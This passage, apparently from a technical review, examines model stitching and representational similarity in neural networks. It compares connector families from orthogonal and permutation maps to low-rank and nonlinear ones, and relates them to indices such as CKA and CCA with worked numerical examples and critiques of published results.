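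Almudévar and Ortega instead build on usable information, a notion that Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020. It counts only what a predictor from a specified family can extract. For a family $\mathcal{V}$, labels $Y$ and a representation $Z$, the remaining uncertainty is the lowest cross-entropy that any predictor in the family achieves:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[z](y)\big],$$

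where $f[z](y)$ is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label. The usable information in $Z$ is the amount by which seeing $Z$ reduces this uncertainty.

To apply this to stitching, let $Z_1$ be the source's representation, $Z_2$ the target representation and $h_2$ the receiver. The predictive family consists of the receiver reading $Z_2$ directly, plus the receiver reading $Z_1$ through each allowed connector. Almudévar and Ortega prove that the usable information which $Z_2$ adds to $Z_1$ is then

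$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z_2 \to Y \mid Z_1) = \max\Big(0,\; \inf_{T \in \mathcal{S}} \mathcal{L}(h_2 \circ T, Z_1) - \mathcal{L}(h_2, Z_2)\Big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the expected cross-entropy. This is the stitching penalty, with negative values replaced by zero. Suppose the receiver's original network has a loss of 0.30, and the best stitched loss is 0.45 with orthogonal connectors and 0.32 with affine ones. The target representation then adds 0.15 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm) beyond what an orthogonal connector can deliver, but only 0.02 beyond what an affine one can.

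The proof is short because the predictive family is built from the stitching experiment, and none of its predictors can use both representations at once. The theorem therefore gives no independent evidence that stitching measures similarity correctly. It is useful because it makes the connector family part of the quantity's definition. Setting negative values to zero also hides cases, visible in the original penalty, where the source is better than the representation it replaces.

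Explained variance fits the same scheme. If the connector predicts the target representation itself, and its errors are Gaussian with fixed variance, cross-entropy becomes squared error plus a constant. The best connector in a family then minimises the remaining uncertainty about $Z_2$ given $Z_1$.

Almudévar and Ortega computed this score for all 12,459 of their layer pairs under three families of maps. For every pair, affine maps scored highest, followed by orthogonal maps with scale and then purely orthogonal maps. Since a theorem already guarantees this order for exact solutions, the experiment mainly confirms that the fits were good enough to preserve it. The size of the gaps would be more informative, but they show it in a plot without summary statistics.

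### Similarity indices as hidden connector families

CKA and similar indices use no connector, but each ignores the changes to a representation made by a certain family of maps. The table gives the results of five measures on the original $A$ and $B$ from the worked example. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the combinations of neurons in the two representations that correlate most strongly.

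| Measure, with columns centred | Changes that do not affect it | Value for $A$ and $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| Procrustes distance | orthogonal maps | 2.83 (0 means identical) |
| Procrustes with scale, explained variance | orthogonal maps, uniform scaling | 0.80 |
| Linear CKA | orthogonal maps, uniform scaling | 0.78 |
| Explained variance of least squares | any invertible linear map of the source; orthogonal maps and uniform scaling of the target | 1.00 |
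| Mean CCA correlation | any invertible linear map | 1.00 |

The closeness of the second and third values is no accident. For orthogonal maps with scale, the explained variance works out as

$$R^2 = \frac{\lVert A^\top B \rVert_*^2}{\lVert A \rVert_F^2 \, \lVert B \rVert_F^2},$$

which is the squared cosine of the Riemannian shape distance, a measure that *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) reviews. CKA is also computed from the singular values of $A^\top B$, but it squares them before adding them up. This gives more weight to the directions that the two representations share most strongly.

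Almudévar and Ortega tested the connection on trained networks by comparing three indices with the variance explained by orthogonal maps with scale. The fit was close for CKA ($R^2 = 0.937$) and for representational similarity analysis (RSA, $R^2 = 0.912$), which checks whether two representations rank the distances between pairs of inputs in the same order. It was much looser for SVCCA ($R^2 = 0.650$), which keeps only the leading principal components of each representation and then applies CCA.

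These figures come only from fully connected networks, which make up 2,205 of the 12,459 pairs. Almudévar and Ortega left out the convolutional networks because a 1×1 connector preserves the spatial grid, which CKA and RSA do not take into account. The close fit therefore does not cover the image networks used in most stitching experiments.

They attribute SVCCA's looser fit to the components it discards, which a connector can still use. SVCCA also ignores unequal stretching within the components it keeps, which may be a second reason. The linear family could therefore be a closer match for SVCCA, but they did not report that comparison.

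A high index also doesn't show which map to use. Csiszárik and colleagues point out that CKA cannot serve as the objective for direct matching, because rotating a good connector's output leaves CKA unchanged but usually ruins the receiver's predictions. CCA is even less suitable, because invertible linear maps don't change it, so its value stays the same throughout the training of an invertible linear connector.

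### Maps with an inverse and maps that discard

Some connector families are groups in the mathematical sense, meaning that each family contains the identity map, the composition of any two of its maps, and the inverse of each map. Orthogonal maps form a group, with or without scaling, and so do invertible linear maps and invertible affine maps.

If the family of connectors is a group $\mathcal{G}$, transforming the source by any $G \in \mathcal{G}$ does not change the score. Any connector $T$ for the original source can be replaced exactly by $G^{-1}$ followed by $T$, which is also in the family. The set of achievable hybrids therefore stays the same, and so does the best one. Bansal and colleagues present this as an advantage of stitching over fixed indices, since researchers can choose which transformations leave the score unchanged by including them in the connector family.

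The full linear and affine families are not groups, because they include maps with no inverse, which can delete a direction. Suppose the source is the $A$ of the worked example with a third neuron added, whose activations on the four inputs are 2, −2, 2 and −2. The target is $A$ padded with a column of zeros.

| Family | Source to target | Target to source |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | −3.00 | 0.20 |
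| Orthogonal with scale | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Linear | 1.00 | 0.20 |

From source to target, a linear connector multiplies the third neuron by zero and fits perfectly. An orthogonal connector must preserve lengths, so it has to put the third neuron's activity somewhere. In the other direction no linear map can recreate the missing neuron. With general linear or affine connectors, then, a perfect score means that the source contains the target, which is weaker than the two being equivalent. (A later section discusses the remedy of testing both directions.)

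Bansal and colleagues consider a connector's ability to discard information desirable, as with their columns of random numbers. Discarding the third neuron is reasonable in a functional test, because the receiver does not use it, but much less so when the claim is that two networks organise information in the same way, because that neuron carries 80% of the source's variance.

Direct matching also depends on how the target representation is scaled. Suppose someone stretches one axis of the target representation and adjusts the receiver's next layer so that the receiver's original network still computes the same function. The best task loss with affine connectors does not change, because the connector can apply the same stretch. But the explained variance generally does change, because errors along the stretched axis now count for more. *Generalized Shape Metrics* shows that if the allowed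 maps form a group and preserve all distances, which for linear maps means they are orthogonal, then the smallest distance between two representations is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. Two representations that are both close to a third must then be close to each other, which least-squares regression does not guarantee.

### Which differences should count

The argument for treating representations as equivalent when they differ only by an invertible linear map is that the next layer could absorb the map's inverse, just as it can absorb a 1×1 connector. Klabunde and colleagues trace this argument to Raghu and colleagues, who introduced SVCCA in 2017.

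Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argue that this is too permissive. Their first objection is that least squares can match any target exactly on a small dataset, as with the unrestricted affine map fitted on 100 images. They prove that if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, and the inputs' activations are linearly independent, then any measure unaffected by invertible linear maps cannot distinguish between representations.

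Orthogonal maps cannot fit arbitrary targets, because they preserve the angles between inputs. If two inputs are perpendicular in the source and 60° apart in the target, no orthogonal map can match them, however many neurons there are. But when neurons far outnumber inputs, a rotation can match two tables of random noise almost perfectly. With one row per input, the rows within each table are nearly perpendicular to one another, and all the rows in both tables are nearly equal in length.

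Their other objection is that stretching the activations changes what a network learns, because gradient descent learns fastest along directions in which its inputs vary most. Rotating the activations does not change what it learns, as long as the distribution of initial weights has no preferred direction. Kornblith and colleagues also found that networks trained from different initialisations have similar large principal components. A measure that ignores stretching discards this agreement, because it gives the same score to two networks that share only their largest components as to two that share only their smallest.

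Linear connectors test whether the receiver's next layer could have learned to take the source's representation as input, while orthogonal connectors test whether training arranged the two representations in the same way. Orthogonal agreement also has some functional meaning. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) proves upper and lower bounds relating the Procrustes distance between suitably normalised representations to the average difference between their linear readouts over many tasks. However, a receiver performs only one task, and its result may be far from that average.

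Some receivers use only the geometry of the embeddings. Face-recognition systems, for example, typically use the angle or distance between two photographs' embeddings to decide whether they show the same person. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tests several linear maps between networks' embeddings and describes Procrustes as the one that best preserves these comparisons. An unrestricted map could bring each embedding closer to its target on average and still change which faces count as a match.

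*Generalized Shape Metrics* defines a range of measures between these extremes. A setting $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 controls how far to even out the variances of a representation's principal components before fitting a rotation. At $\alpha = 1$ the data are only centred, and the measure is unaffected by rotations and shifts. At $\alpha = 0$ all the variances become equal, and the measure is unaffected by any invertible affine map. Values in between reduce the influence of stretching without removing it.

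Experiments on trained networks suggest that rotations are often enough for classification. Csiszárik and colleagues found that Procrustes connectors reached the same accuracy as least-squares connectors in convolutional networks that differed only in their training run, but they claimed this only for later layers and gave no figures. Maiorca and colleagues conclude from their classification results that pretrained encoders are related by mostly orthogonal maps. Their evidence is weaker than it looks because the linear maps they compared against had probably overfitted. They also standardised every neuron first, so their "orthogonal" connector includes a separate scale for each neuron on both sides and allows more transformations than Procrustes alone.

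Autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it, gave a different result. Maiorca and colleagues trained pairs of them from different random seeds and translated between their 500-dimensional codes, this time with 1,000 anchors. On MNIST, the average cosine similarity between translated and target codes was higher for more general maps, at 0.90 for orthogonal, 0.92 for linear and 0.94 for affine. They infer that autoencoder codes differ by more than a rotation. The choice of map hardly affected the output, though, with a reconstruction error of 0.02 for all three.

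## Permutation, sparse and low-rank connectors

An orthogonal connector can build each target neuron from all the source neurons, so a good stitch shows that two layers match as a whole, but not that any single neuron in one has a counterpart in the other. Permutation, sparse and low-rank connectors test more specific claims.

| Connector | Restriction on the matrix $M$ | Free parameters for 512 channels | What a good stitch suggests |
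|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation with scaling | one positive entry in each row and column, zeros elsewhere | 512, plus a choice of order | neurons correspond one to one |
| Sparse, 90% zeros | most entries are zero, in any pattern | about 26,200, plus a choice of positions | each target neuron corresponds to a small group of source neurons |
| Rank 4 | a 512×4 matrix times a 4×512 matrix | 4,080 | the receiver needs only four combinations of source neurons |

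### Maps that pass through an activation function

In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) derive the first of these families from the activation function, the non-linear function a layer applies to each neuron separately. Many image networks use ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

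Let $z$ be the row of numbers at a layer just before the activation function $\sigma$. The intertwiner group of $\sigma$ consists of every invertible matrix $A$ for which some invertible matrix $B$ satisfies

$$\sigma(zA) = \sigma(z)B \quad \text{for all } z.$$

Mixing the neurons by $A$ before the activation function then has the same effect as mixing them by $B$ afterwards. We can therefore build $A$ into the weights before $\sigma$ and the inverse of $B$ into the weights after it without changing the function the network computes. Both versions have the same training loss, although weight decay (a penalty on large weights) favours some scales over others.

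For ReLU, the inputs $e_i$ and $-e_i$ determine the whole group, where $e_i$ is the row with 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. Setting $z = e_i$ shows that row $i$ of $B$ is the ReLU of row $i$ of $A$. Setting $z = -e_i$ makes the right-hand side zero, so the ReLU of minus row $i$ of $A$ must also be zero. Therefore $A$ has no negative entries, and $B = A$.

Now suppose column $k$ of $A$ had two positive entries, $a_{ik}$ and $a_{jk}$. Choose $z$ with $a_{jk}$ in position $i$, $-a_{ik}$ in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. Entry $k$ of $zA$ is $a_{jk}a_{ik} - a_{ik}a_{jk} = 0$, and ReLU leaves it at zero. But ReLU removes the negative number from $z$ itself, so entry $k$ of $\sigma(z)A$ is $a_{jk}a_{ik}$, which is positive. The two sides disagree, so each column can have only one positive entry. Because $A$ is invertible, these entries must also lie in different rows, which gives

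$$A = PD,$$

where $P$ is a permutation matrix and $D$ is diagonal with positive entries. Every such matrix qualifies, because $\text{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\text{ReLU}(z)$ for any $c > 0$.

Even with just two neurons, a matrix applied after a ReLU cannot always reproduce the effect of a rotation applied before it. Rotating $(0, -1)$ by 45° gives $(0.71, -0.71)$, which ReLU turns into $(0.71, 0)$. Without the rotation, ReLU turns $(0, -1)$ into $(0, 0)$, and every matrix $B$ maps $(0, 0)$ to itself, so none can produce $(0.71, 0)$.

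Other activation functions have different groups. For the sigmoid and GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU common in transformers), the group contains only permutations. Without an activation function, it contains every invertible matrix.

Godfrey and colleagues found some independent evidence that ReLU gives individual neurons a special role. They counted how many units in an image classifier respond selectively to a labelled concept, such as an object or a texture, then rotated the activations and counted again. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the count fell as the rotation grew. It did not fall in a version with no ReLU at the end of its residual blocks, although that network started with far fewer such units.

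### When reordering and rescaling are enough

If a network $f$ is a plain chain of layers, we can choose a matrix from the group for each hidden layer. Building these matrices and their inverses into the weights gives a second network $g$ that computes the same function. With ReLU, for example, doubling the weights and bias that feed a neuron doubles its activation, and halving the weights that leave it cancels the change. At layer $l$, the activations of $g$ are those of $f$ multiplied by the matrix $B_l$.

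Godfrey and colleagues show that $f$ and $g$ can be stitched at layer $l$ with no loss of accuracy if the connector family contains all the matrices $B$ of the group (Theorem 4.2), because the connector $a \mapsto aB_l$ turns the source's activations into exactly the target representation. They show that the result also holds for networks with batch normalisation.

The paper's introduction calls the group the minimal viable stitching layer, but the theorem proves only that the group is large enough. The theorem also covers only pairs of networks that compute the same function. Networks from separate training runs compute different functions, so experiments are needed to test whether permutations and scales can join them.

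Skip connections limit the theorem further. They add a block's input to its output, so both must have their neurons in the same order and at the same scale. The theorem's argument then works at the ends of blocks only if every layer joined by skip connections uses the same transformation.

Stitching fails inside a residual block because the skip connection bypasses the connector. Suppose the receiver has two neurons in the opposite order from the source. The block's input is (3, 0) and its inner layers add (1, 0), so the source would produce (4, 0) and the correct output for the receiver is (0, 4). A connector inside the block reorders the inner layers' contribution to (0, 1), but the skip connection still adds (3, 0) in the source's order, so the sum is (3, 1) instead of (0, 4).

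### Stitching with permutations and scales

Godfrey and colleagues tested the restricted family by stitching 32 pairs of small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds. The connector could only reorder channels and multiply each by a positive number. The networks averaged 91.3% accuracy and had no skip connections. Each had four ReLU layers, with 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels.

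Gradient descent cannot search over permutations directly, because there is no small step from one ordering to another. The researchers therefore let $P$ be any doubly stochastic matrix, a matrix with no negative entries whose rows and columns each sum to 1. After every gradient step, they set negative entries to zero and rescaled the columns and rows in turn, 16 times, to bring the sums back to 1. They also rewarded matrices with a large norm, because permutations have the largest norm in this set. (For two neurons, the squared entries of a permutation sum to 2, and those of an even mixture of the two permutations sum to 1.) They kept the scales fixed at 1 for the first 10 of 20 epochs so that the ordering could settle before the scales changed.

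Before testing, the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the exact best one-to-one assignment, replaced $P$ with the closest true permutation. A final pass over the training images updated the receiver's batch-normalisation statistics without changing any weights. The paper calls this step critical, because the statistics would otherwise describe the activations from the earlier, blended connector. Any update of these statistics also makes the test slightly more lenient.

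The penalty was the average accuracy of the two original networks minus that of the stitched network. It was under about 10 points at all but one of the four layers. Unrestricted 1×1 connectors (which the paper calls affine, although they had no bias) came close to the original accuracy. The paper plots the penalties for each layer without listing their values, but with both kinds of connector the penalty rose up to the third ReLU layer and fell at the fourth, so the exception must be the third.

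Since separately trained networks usually fail when joined with no connector, most of the mismatch in these small networks comes from the order and scale of their channels. The remaining gap is harder to interpret because part of it may come from gradient descent missing a better permutation. A second search method took more than ten times as long and gave comparable results, which is mild evidence that the search was adequate.

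The rest of the gap probably comes from features that are spread across several neurons. Godfrey and colleagues suggest that the cause is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each feature. If these combinations differ between training runs, no reordering of the neurons can align them.

Results on ResNets were worse, as expected from the caveat about skip connections. Penalties were generally higher inside residual blocks, and at one layer inside a ResNet-18 block, accuracy was no better than chance, which the researchers could not explain. Unrestricted 1×1 connectors also had higher penalties inside blocks. Csiszárik and colleagues, who also stitched ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10, describe their results inside blocks as very similar to those at the ends. The two experiments fitted connectors differently, and neither paper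 explains the disagreement.

### Matching neurons without a receiver

Researchers can also look for corresponding neurons by comparing activations directly. Suppose two source neurons and two target neurons have these similarities.

| | Target neuron 1 | Target neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source neuron 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Source neuron 2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Pairing the most similar neurons first gives a total similarity of 0.90 + 0.10 = 1.00. The best one-to-one assignment swaps the partners and gives 0.80 + 0.85 = 1.65. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) looks for the optimal assignment, using compact signatures of the inputs that activate each neuron.

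*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) instead keeps a pair only if each neuron is the other's nearest neighbour, and calls the matched neurons "Rosetta Neurons". In the example, this rule keeps only the pair with similarity 0.90 and leaves the other two neurons unmatched. Unlike a permutation connector, which has to pair every neuron, the mutual rule can show how many neurons have a good counterpart.

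That number may be small in language models. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) cites a 2024 test on five separately trained GPT-2 models, in which only 1–5% of neurons met the threshold for universality. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) concludes, more moderately, that networks share the tuning of single neurons more than chance would produce. Its measure ignores the order of neurons but changes under rotation, and it compares layers of different widths by splitting a neuron's match among several others. These findings are compatible with the stitching result, because a receiver can tolerate many imperfect pairs that would fail a strict threshold.

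Godfrey and colleagues also compared activations directly in their small networks. On a scale where 1 means identical up to the allowed maps, similarity under permutations with scaling was 0.62 at the first ReLU layer and 0.44 at the third. Under orthogonal maps it was 0.77 and 0.51. The two scores are probably not on a common scale, so the apparently modest gaps between them may be misleading. In a variant with 512 channels at every layer, the permutation score at the second layer was 0.76, higher than the orthogonal score of 0.67. Every permutation is orthogonal, so this could not happen if both scores normalised the activations in the same way.

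### Why permutations suit some parts of a transformer

A transformer block adds its output to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. No activation function acts on this vector, so nothing ties its features to single neurons. Godfrey and colleagues took image transformers with 98% accuracy and stitched them after each block. They found large penalties when the connector was limited to permutations with scaling, which they attribute to the missing activation function.

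*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) works out which maps each part of a transformer allows. The residual stream passes through a normalisation step that rescales each vector by its length. A rotation does not change the length, so it passes through unchanged. (This holds exactly for RMSNorm, and the more common LayerNorm can be rewritten in terms of it.) Inside the feed-forward layers, a GELU activation allows only permutations. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) notes that each block's feed-forward layer can have its own independent permutation.

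Theus and colleagues tested this account by aligning the neurons of two separately trained networks and then moving in a straight line from one set of weights to the other. The barrier in the table is the largest amount by which the loss along that line exceeded the weighted average of the two networks' losses.

| Alignment | Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | Small GPT-2 |
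|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Permutations, including in the residual stream | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| The same, but an orthogonal map in the residual stream | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

These experiments blend weights rather than stitch networks, and the models have only six layers. They still suggest that if a permutation connector performs poorly in the residual stream, this is weak evidence of a real difference, because the residual streams of two networks that compute the same function can differ by a rotation. The same failure in a feed-forward layer would be stronger evidence.

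### Sparse connectors

A permutation connector also fails when one network uses several neurons to do what the other does with one. Theus and colleagues point out that $\text{ReLU}(z) = \text{ReLU}(0.3z) + \text{ReLU}(0.7z)$, so a network can replace one neuron with two scaled-down copies and still compute the same function. A connector that adds the copies together recovers the original neuron's output, but a permutation can't do this because it pairs neurons one to one.

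Sparse connectors allow such groups. The usual way to get one is to add an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the connector's weights, to the fitting objective. For direct matching, Csiszárik and colleagues minimise

$$\lVert AM - B \rVert_F + \alpha \sum_{i,j} |m_{ij}|,$$

where a larger $\alpha$ gives more zeros. A single weight shows why. If the best unpenalised value is 0.8, minimising $(m - 0.8)^2 + 0.4|m|$ gives 0.6. If the best value is 0.1, the same penalty gives exactly 0. The penalty therefore removes weak connections and also shrinks the ones it keeps.

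Csiszárik and colleagues fitted sparse connectors between ten-layer networks on CIFAR-10, setting every weight below 0.0001 to zero. With direct matching, relative accuracy dropped drastically once about 80–90% of the entries were zero. Task-loss matching lost accuracy much more slowly and still found useful alignments at that sparsity. The researchers conclude that some sparse alignment is possible, but that two layers usually can't be matched by pairing neurons. Some of the lost accuracy may arise because the sparsity penalty shrinks the surviving weights, and refitting those weights without the penalty would test this.

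The number of source neurons per target neuron is easier to compare across papers than a sparsity percentage, because the same percentage leaves more source neurons in a wider layer. These networks have at most 64 channels. At that width, 80–90% sparsity still leaves each target neuron with 6 to 13 source neurons on average, while a permutation, which uses one source neuron per target neuron, is 98.4% sparse. At 512 channels, a permutation is 99.8% sparse.

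Godfrey and colleagues fitted L1-penalised connectors to their own networks and found that permutations with scaling had low penalties for their level of sparsity. At the last ReLU layer, one setting of the L1 penalty produced a connector with almost the same sparsity and accuracy as the permutation, although it wasn't required to match neurons one to one.

A sparse connector can score well while ignoring much of the source, because sparsity alone does not stop several target neurons from using the same source neuron. In the earlier example with two neurons and four inputs, if each target neuron may use only one source neuron, the best choice is for both to use the first, which explains 0.90 of the variance. If they must use different source neurons, as in a one-to-one match, the explained variance falls to 0.50.

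### Low-rank connectors

A connector has rank at most $k$ if it can be written as $M = UV$, where $U$ has $k$ columns and $V$ has $k$ rows. The connector reduces the source's activations to $k$ numbers, then computes every target neuron's activation from them. Each of the $k$ numbers may combine all the source neurons, so this family tests for a small shared subspace regardless of which neurons carry it.

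For direct matching, the best map of rank $k$ has a closed form called reduced-rank regression. Csiszárik and colleagues start from the least-squares map $M_{\text{LS}}$, take the singular value decomposition of its output $AM_{\text{LS}}$, and keep the first $k$ directions:

$$M = M_{\text{LS}} V_k V_k^\top,$$

where the columns of $V_k$ are the leading right singular vectors. For task-loss matching they train the two factors $U$ and $V$ by gradient descent. With ranks of 4, 8 and 16, task-loss matching gave higher accuracy than direct matching at the same rank, because the directions with the most variance are not always the ones the receiver needs.

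Explained variance can be a misleading way to judge such a map, as the two-neuron example shows. The best rank-1 map explains 0.90 of the variance, more than the best orthogonal map with scale (0.80). But it sends the second and fourth inputs to the same point, (0, 0), so no receiver could distinguish them. A permutation explains far less variance but keeps all four inputs distinct.

A similar effect may explain a comparison by Godfrey and colleagues. In their small networks, low-rank connectors had much higher penalties than permutations with scaling, although even a rank-1 connector has more parameters. A rank-$r$ map between layers of $n$ channels has $2nr - r^2$ free parameters. With 512 channels, a rank-1 map has 1,023 parameters, while a permutation with scaling has 512 scales. The rank-1 map still takes more bits to specify when the choice of permutation is counted, because one of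 the $512!$ orderings takes about 3,900 bits and the 511 extra parameters take over 16,000 at 32-bit precision.

They present this as evidence that the symmetries of ReLU account for much of the difference between trained networks. The result only partly supports this, because a rank-1 connector reduces each position to a single number and would do badly even between two identical networks if the receiving network needed more than that. A fairer control would keep all the dimensions and have equally few parameters, such as a fixed random rotation with adjustable scales.

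On ResNet-20, permutations with scaling beat rank-1 connectors at the ends of residual blocks, and sometimes beat rank-2 ones. Inside the blocks, they did worse than every low-rank connector tested. ResNet-20 is also much narrower than the small convolutional networks, with 16 channels in its early layers compared with their 64. A rank-4 connector therefore keeps up to a quarter of the dimensions in ResNet-20 and a sixteenth in the small networks.

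## Nonlinear connectors and the limit where the connector does the work

Every connector so far has multiplied the source's activations by a matrix and usually added a bias. Such a connector can mix, stretch or delete features, but any new feature is a weighted sum of old ones. A nonlinear connector can compute features that the source never computed. With enough capacity, it can replace the receiver's missing early layers, and the stitched network can then perform well without revealing much about the source.

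### Why unlimited connectors make the test trivial

In self-stitching, the simplest case, the source might be a network's first three layers and the receiver everything after layer 9. If the connector family contains the network's own layers 4 to 9, then $T = g_9 \circ \cdots \circ g_4$ restores the original network and there is no penalty. As Almudévar and Ortega point out, such a connector exists from any layer of a network to any later one, so its success is no evidence that the two layers are alike.

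With no limit on the connector, the source needs no layers. For example, if the receiver comes from a ten-class image classifier, the connector could store the activations at the cut for one confidently recognised photograph per class. It could then classify each input image from its raw pixels and output the stored activations for the predicted class. The receiver would only turn those activations back into labels, so the hybrid would be exactly as accurate as the connector's own classification.

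The general result assumes only that the target representation $Z_2$ adds nothing about the labels $Y$ once the source representation $Z_1$ is known. A connector can then map each value of $Z_1$ to an activation drawn at random from those that $Z_2$ takes on inputs with that value. The drawn activations occur with each label as often as the real ones do, so the receiver's expected loss is unchanged. Choosing the best activation for each value of $Z_1$ cannot raise the expected loss. Any source that keeps the target's information about the task therefore passes the stitching test.

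Almudévar and Ortega also claim the converse for receivers that make the best possible predictions from $Z_2$: if the stitched loss equals the original loss, then $Z_1$ must contain all the information that $Z_2$ does about the labels. This does not hold in general. Suppose the label is a fair coin flip, and $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ each match it 90% of the time, with independent errors. Feeding $Z_1$ to the receiver for $Z_2$ leaves the loss at 0.33 nats, as does feeding $Z_2$ to the receiver for $Z_1$. But given both $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, the remaining uncertainty about the label is only 0.18 nats, so each contains information about the label that the other lacks.

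With an unrestricted connector, even an untrained language model would pass the stitching test as the source. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that standard transformer language models with smooth activation functions such as GELU almost surely give different prompts different activations, at random initialisation and after any finite number of training steps. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts that shared activations. Their algorithm recovers a prompt from one layer's activations token by token, trying candidates until one reproduces the observed activations.

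Nikolaou and colleagues did not study stitching, but the consequence is direct. An unlimited connector could recover the prompt and then run the receiver's original early layers on it:

$$T = g_{\le j} \circ (f_{\le i})^{-1}.$$

This reproduces the target representation exactly, so it would pass under direct matching as well as task-loss matching.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found the same limit when matching networks to algorithms. They studied causal abstraction, in which researchers look for a map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables such that changing the activations has the same effect as changing the corresponding variables. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily nonlinear.

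The same result appeared in language models with random weights, tested on completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went out, John gave a book to", where the right answer is Mary. Nonlinear maps reached 100% agreement with the algorithm, although the models could not do the task. All the maps were invertible, so restricting a nonlinear family to invertible maps would not solve the problem.

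### Information without a shared format

The most common nonlinear connector is a two-layer perceptron, applied separately to each position or token:

$$T(a) = \text{ReLU}(aM_1 + b_1)\,M_2 + b_2.$$

Suppose the source has two neurons, with activations (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) on four inputs. The receiver needs a single neuron equal to their product, which is 1, −1, −1 and 1. The best affine connector outputs zero every time and explains none of the variance. A perceptron with two hidden neurons fits the target exactly:

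$$\text{ReLU}(a_1 + a_2) + \text{ReLU}(-a_1 - a_2) - 1.$$

The source determines the target neuron completely, but no affine map can convert the information into the form the receiver uses. A nonlinear connector thus tests whether the information is available, while an affine one also tests whether the two networks encode it similarly. A perceptron connector also adds a hidden layer that the original network did not have, whereas the receiver's next layer can often absorb a linear connector.

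If the hidden layer is at least as wide as the source layer, the perceptron family contains every affine map, because a large enough bias $b_1$ keeps all the hidden neurons positive, so ReLU changes nothing. When both are optimized exactly on the same data, a perceptron of that width therefore does at least as well as an affine connector.

### Three connectors between DINOv2 and SigLIP2

Mai and colleagues compared a linear connector, a perceptron and a more elaborate option based on LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a method for adjusting a trained network cheaply. LoRA freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains only a low-rank addition, giving $W + UV$. Their LoRA connector is the source's own layer $n$ with such additions, so the stitched network is

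$$h = g_{>n} \circ f_n^{\text{LoRA}} \circ f_{\le n-1}.$$

The linear and perceptron connectors process each token separately, but the LoRA connector contains an attention layer, so it can move information between tokens. The token grids already lined up because the image and patch sizes gave both models 24×24 patches.

The test used fMoW, a collection of satellite images. The researchers reduced it to 62 equally common land-use categories, with 14,260 training images. Their standard recipe fits the connector first to the receiver's final features and then to the labels. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

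| Cut after layer | DINOv2 to SigLIP2: linear | perceptron | LoRA | SigLIP2 to DINOv2: linear | perceptron | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26.1 | 51.7 | 49.1 | 50.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |
| 6 | 54.3 | 55.8 | 49.4 | 56.4 | 53.8 | 56.2 |
| 10 | 59.5 | 59.3 | 57.4 | 60.0 | 61.9 | 62.4 |
| 14 | 66.5 | 68.0 | 61.7 | 65.7 | 69.6 | 65.3 |
| 18 | 69.1 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 69.6 | 70.4 | 66.2 |
| 22 | 69.6 | 71.8 | 67.3 | 71.9 | 72.2 | 65.0 |

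The perceptron scores highest in nine of the twelve comparisons, the linear connector in two and LoRA in one, although Mai and colleagues summarise this as the perceptron consistently outperforming the other two. The linear connector and the perceptron are within four points of each other everywhere except at layer 2 in the DINOv2-to-SigLIP2 direction. (Elsewhere the paper gives 59.8 instead of 55.8 for the perceptron at layer 6 in that direction, which would widen its lead over the linear connector there to 5.5 points.) With 1,612 test images, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so many of the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

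The exception, a gap of 25.6 points, might mean that DINOv2's early features contain the information SigLIP2 needs, but in a nonlinear form. It is at least as plausible that the linear connector failed to train. The perceptron, as described earlier, reached only 25.1% here from a random start, and the linear connector's 26.1% looks like the same failure. Retraining the linear connector from several initialisations, or from a closed-form solution, would help distinguish the two explanations.

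The nonlinearity adds little at the other cuts. For this task, an affine map seems to bridge most of the difference between the two models, despite their different training data and objectives.

### Why the LoRA connector does worse

Mai and colleagues describe LoRA as the most expressive of the three connectors because it lets tokens interact. Yet it scored below the perceptron in ten of the twelve comparisons and below the linear connector in ten. They suggest that stitching benefits from some mismatch between the connector's output and the target representation. A connector that reproduced the target perfectly would bring in nothing new from the source, so the hybrid could do no better than the receiver's own model with the same kind of connector inserted.

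The paper's own results count against this explanation. SigLIP2 with a perceptron inserted after layer 22 reached 68.9%, and DINOv2 reached 69.9%. The LoRA hybrids with these receivers reached only 67.3% and 65.0%. Copying the target representation too faithfully might keep a hybrid from exceeding those baselines, but it would not make the hybrid perform worse than them.

A likelier reason is that the LoRA family does not contain the linear family, so the rule that a larger family cannot have a larger penalty does not apply. The LoRA family also may not have more trainable parameters. At the models' width of 1,024, a linear connector has about a million, while rank-8 additions to every weight matrix in a transformer layer would have about 150,000.

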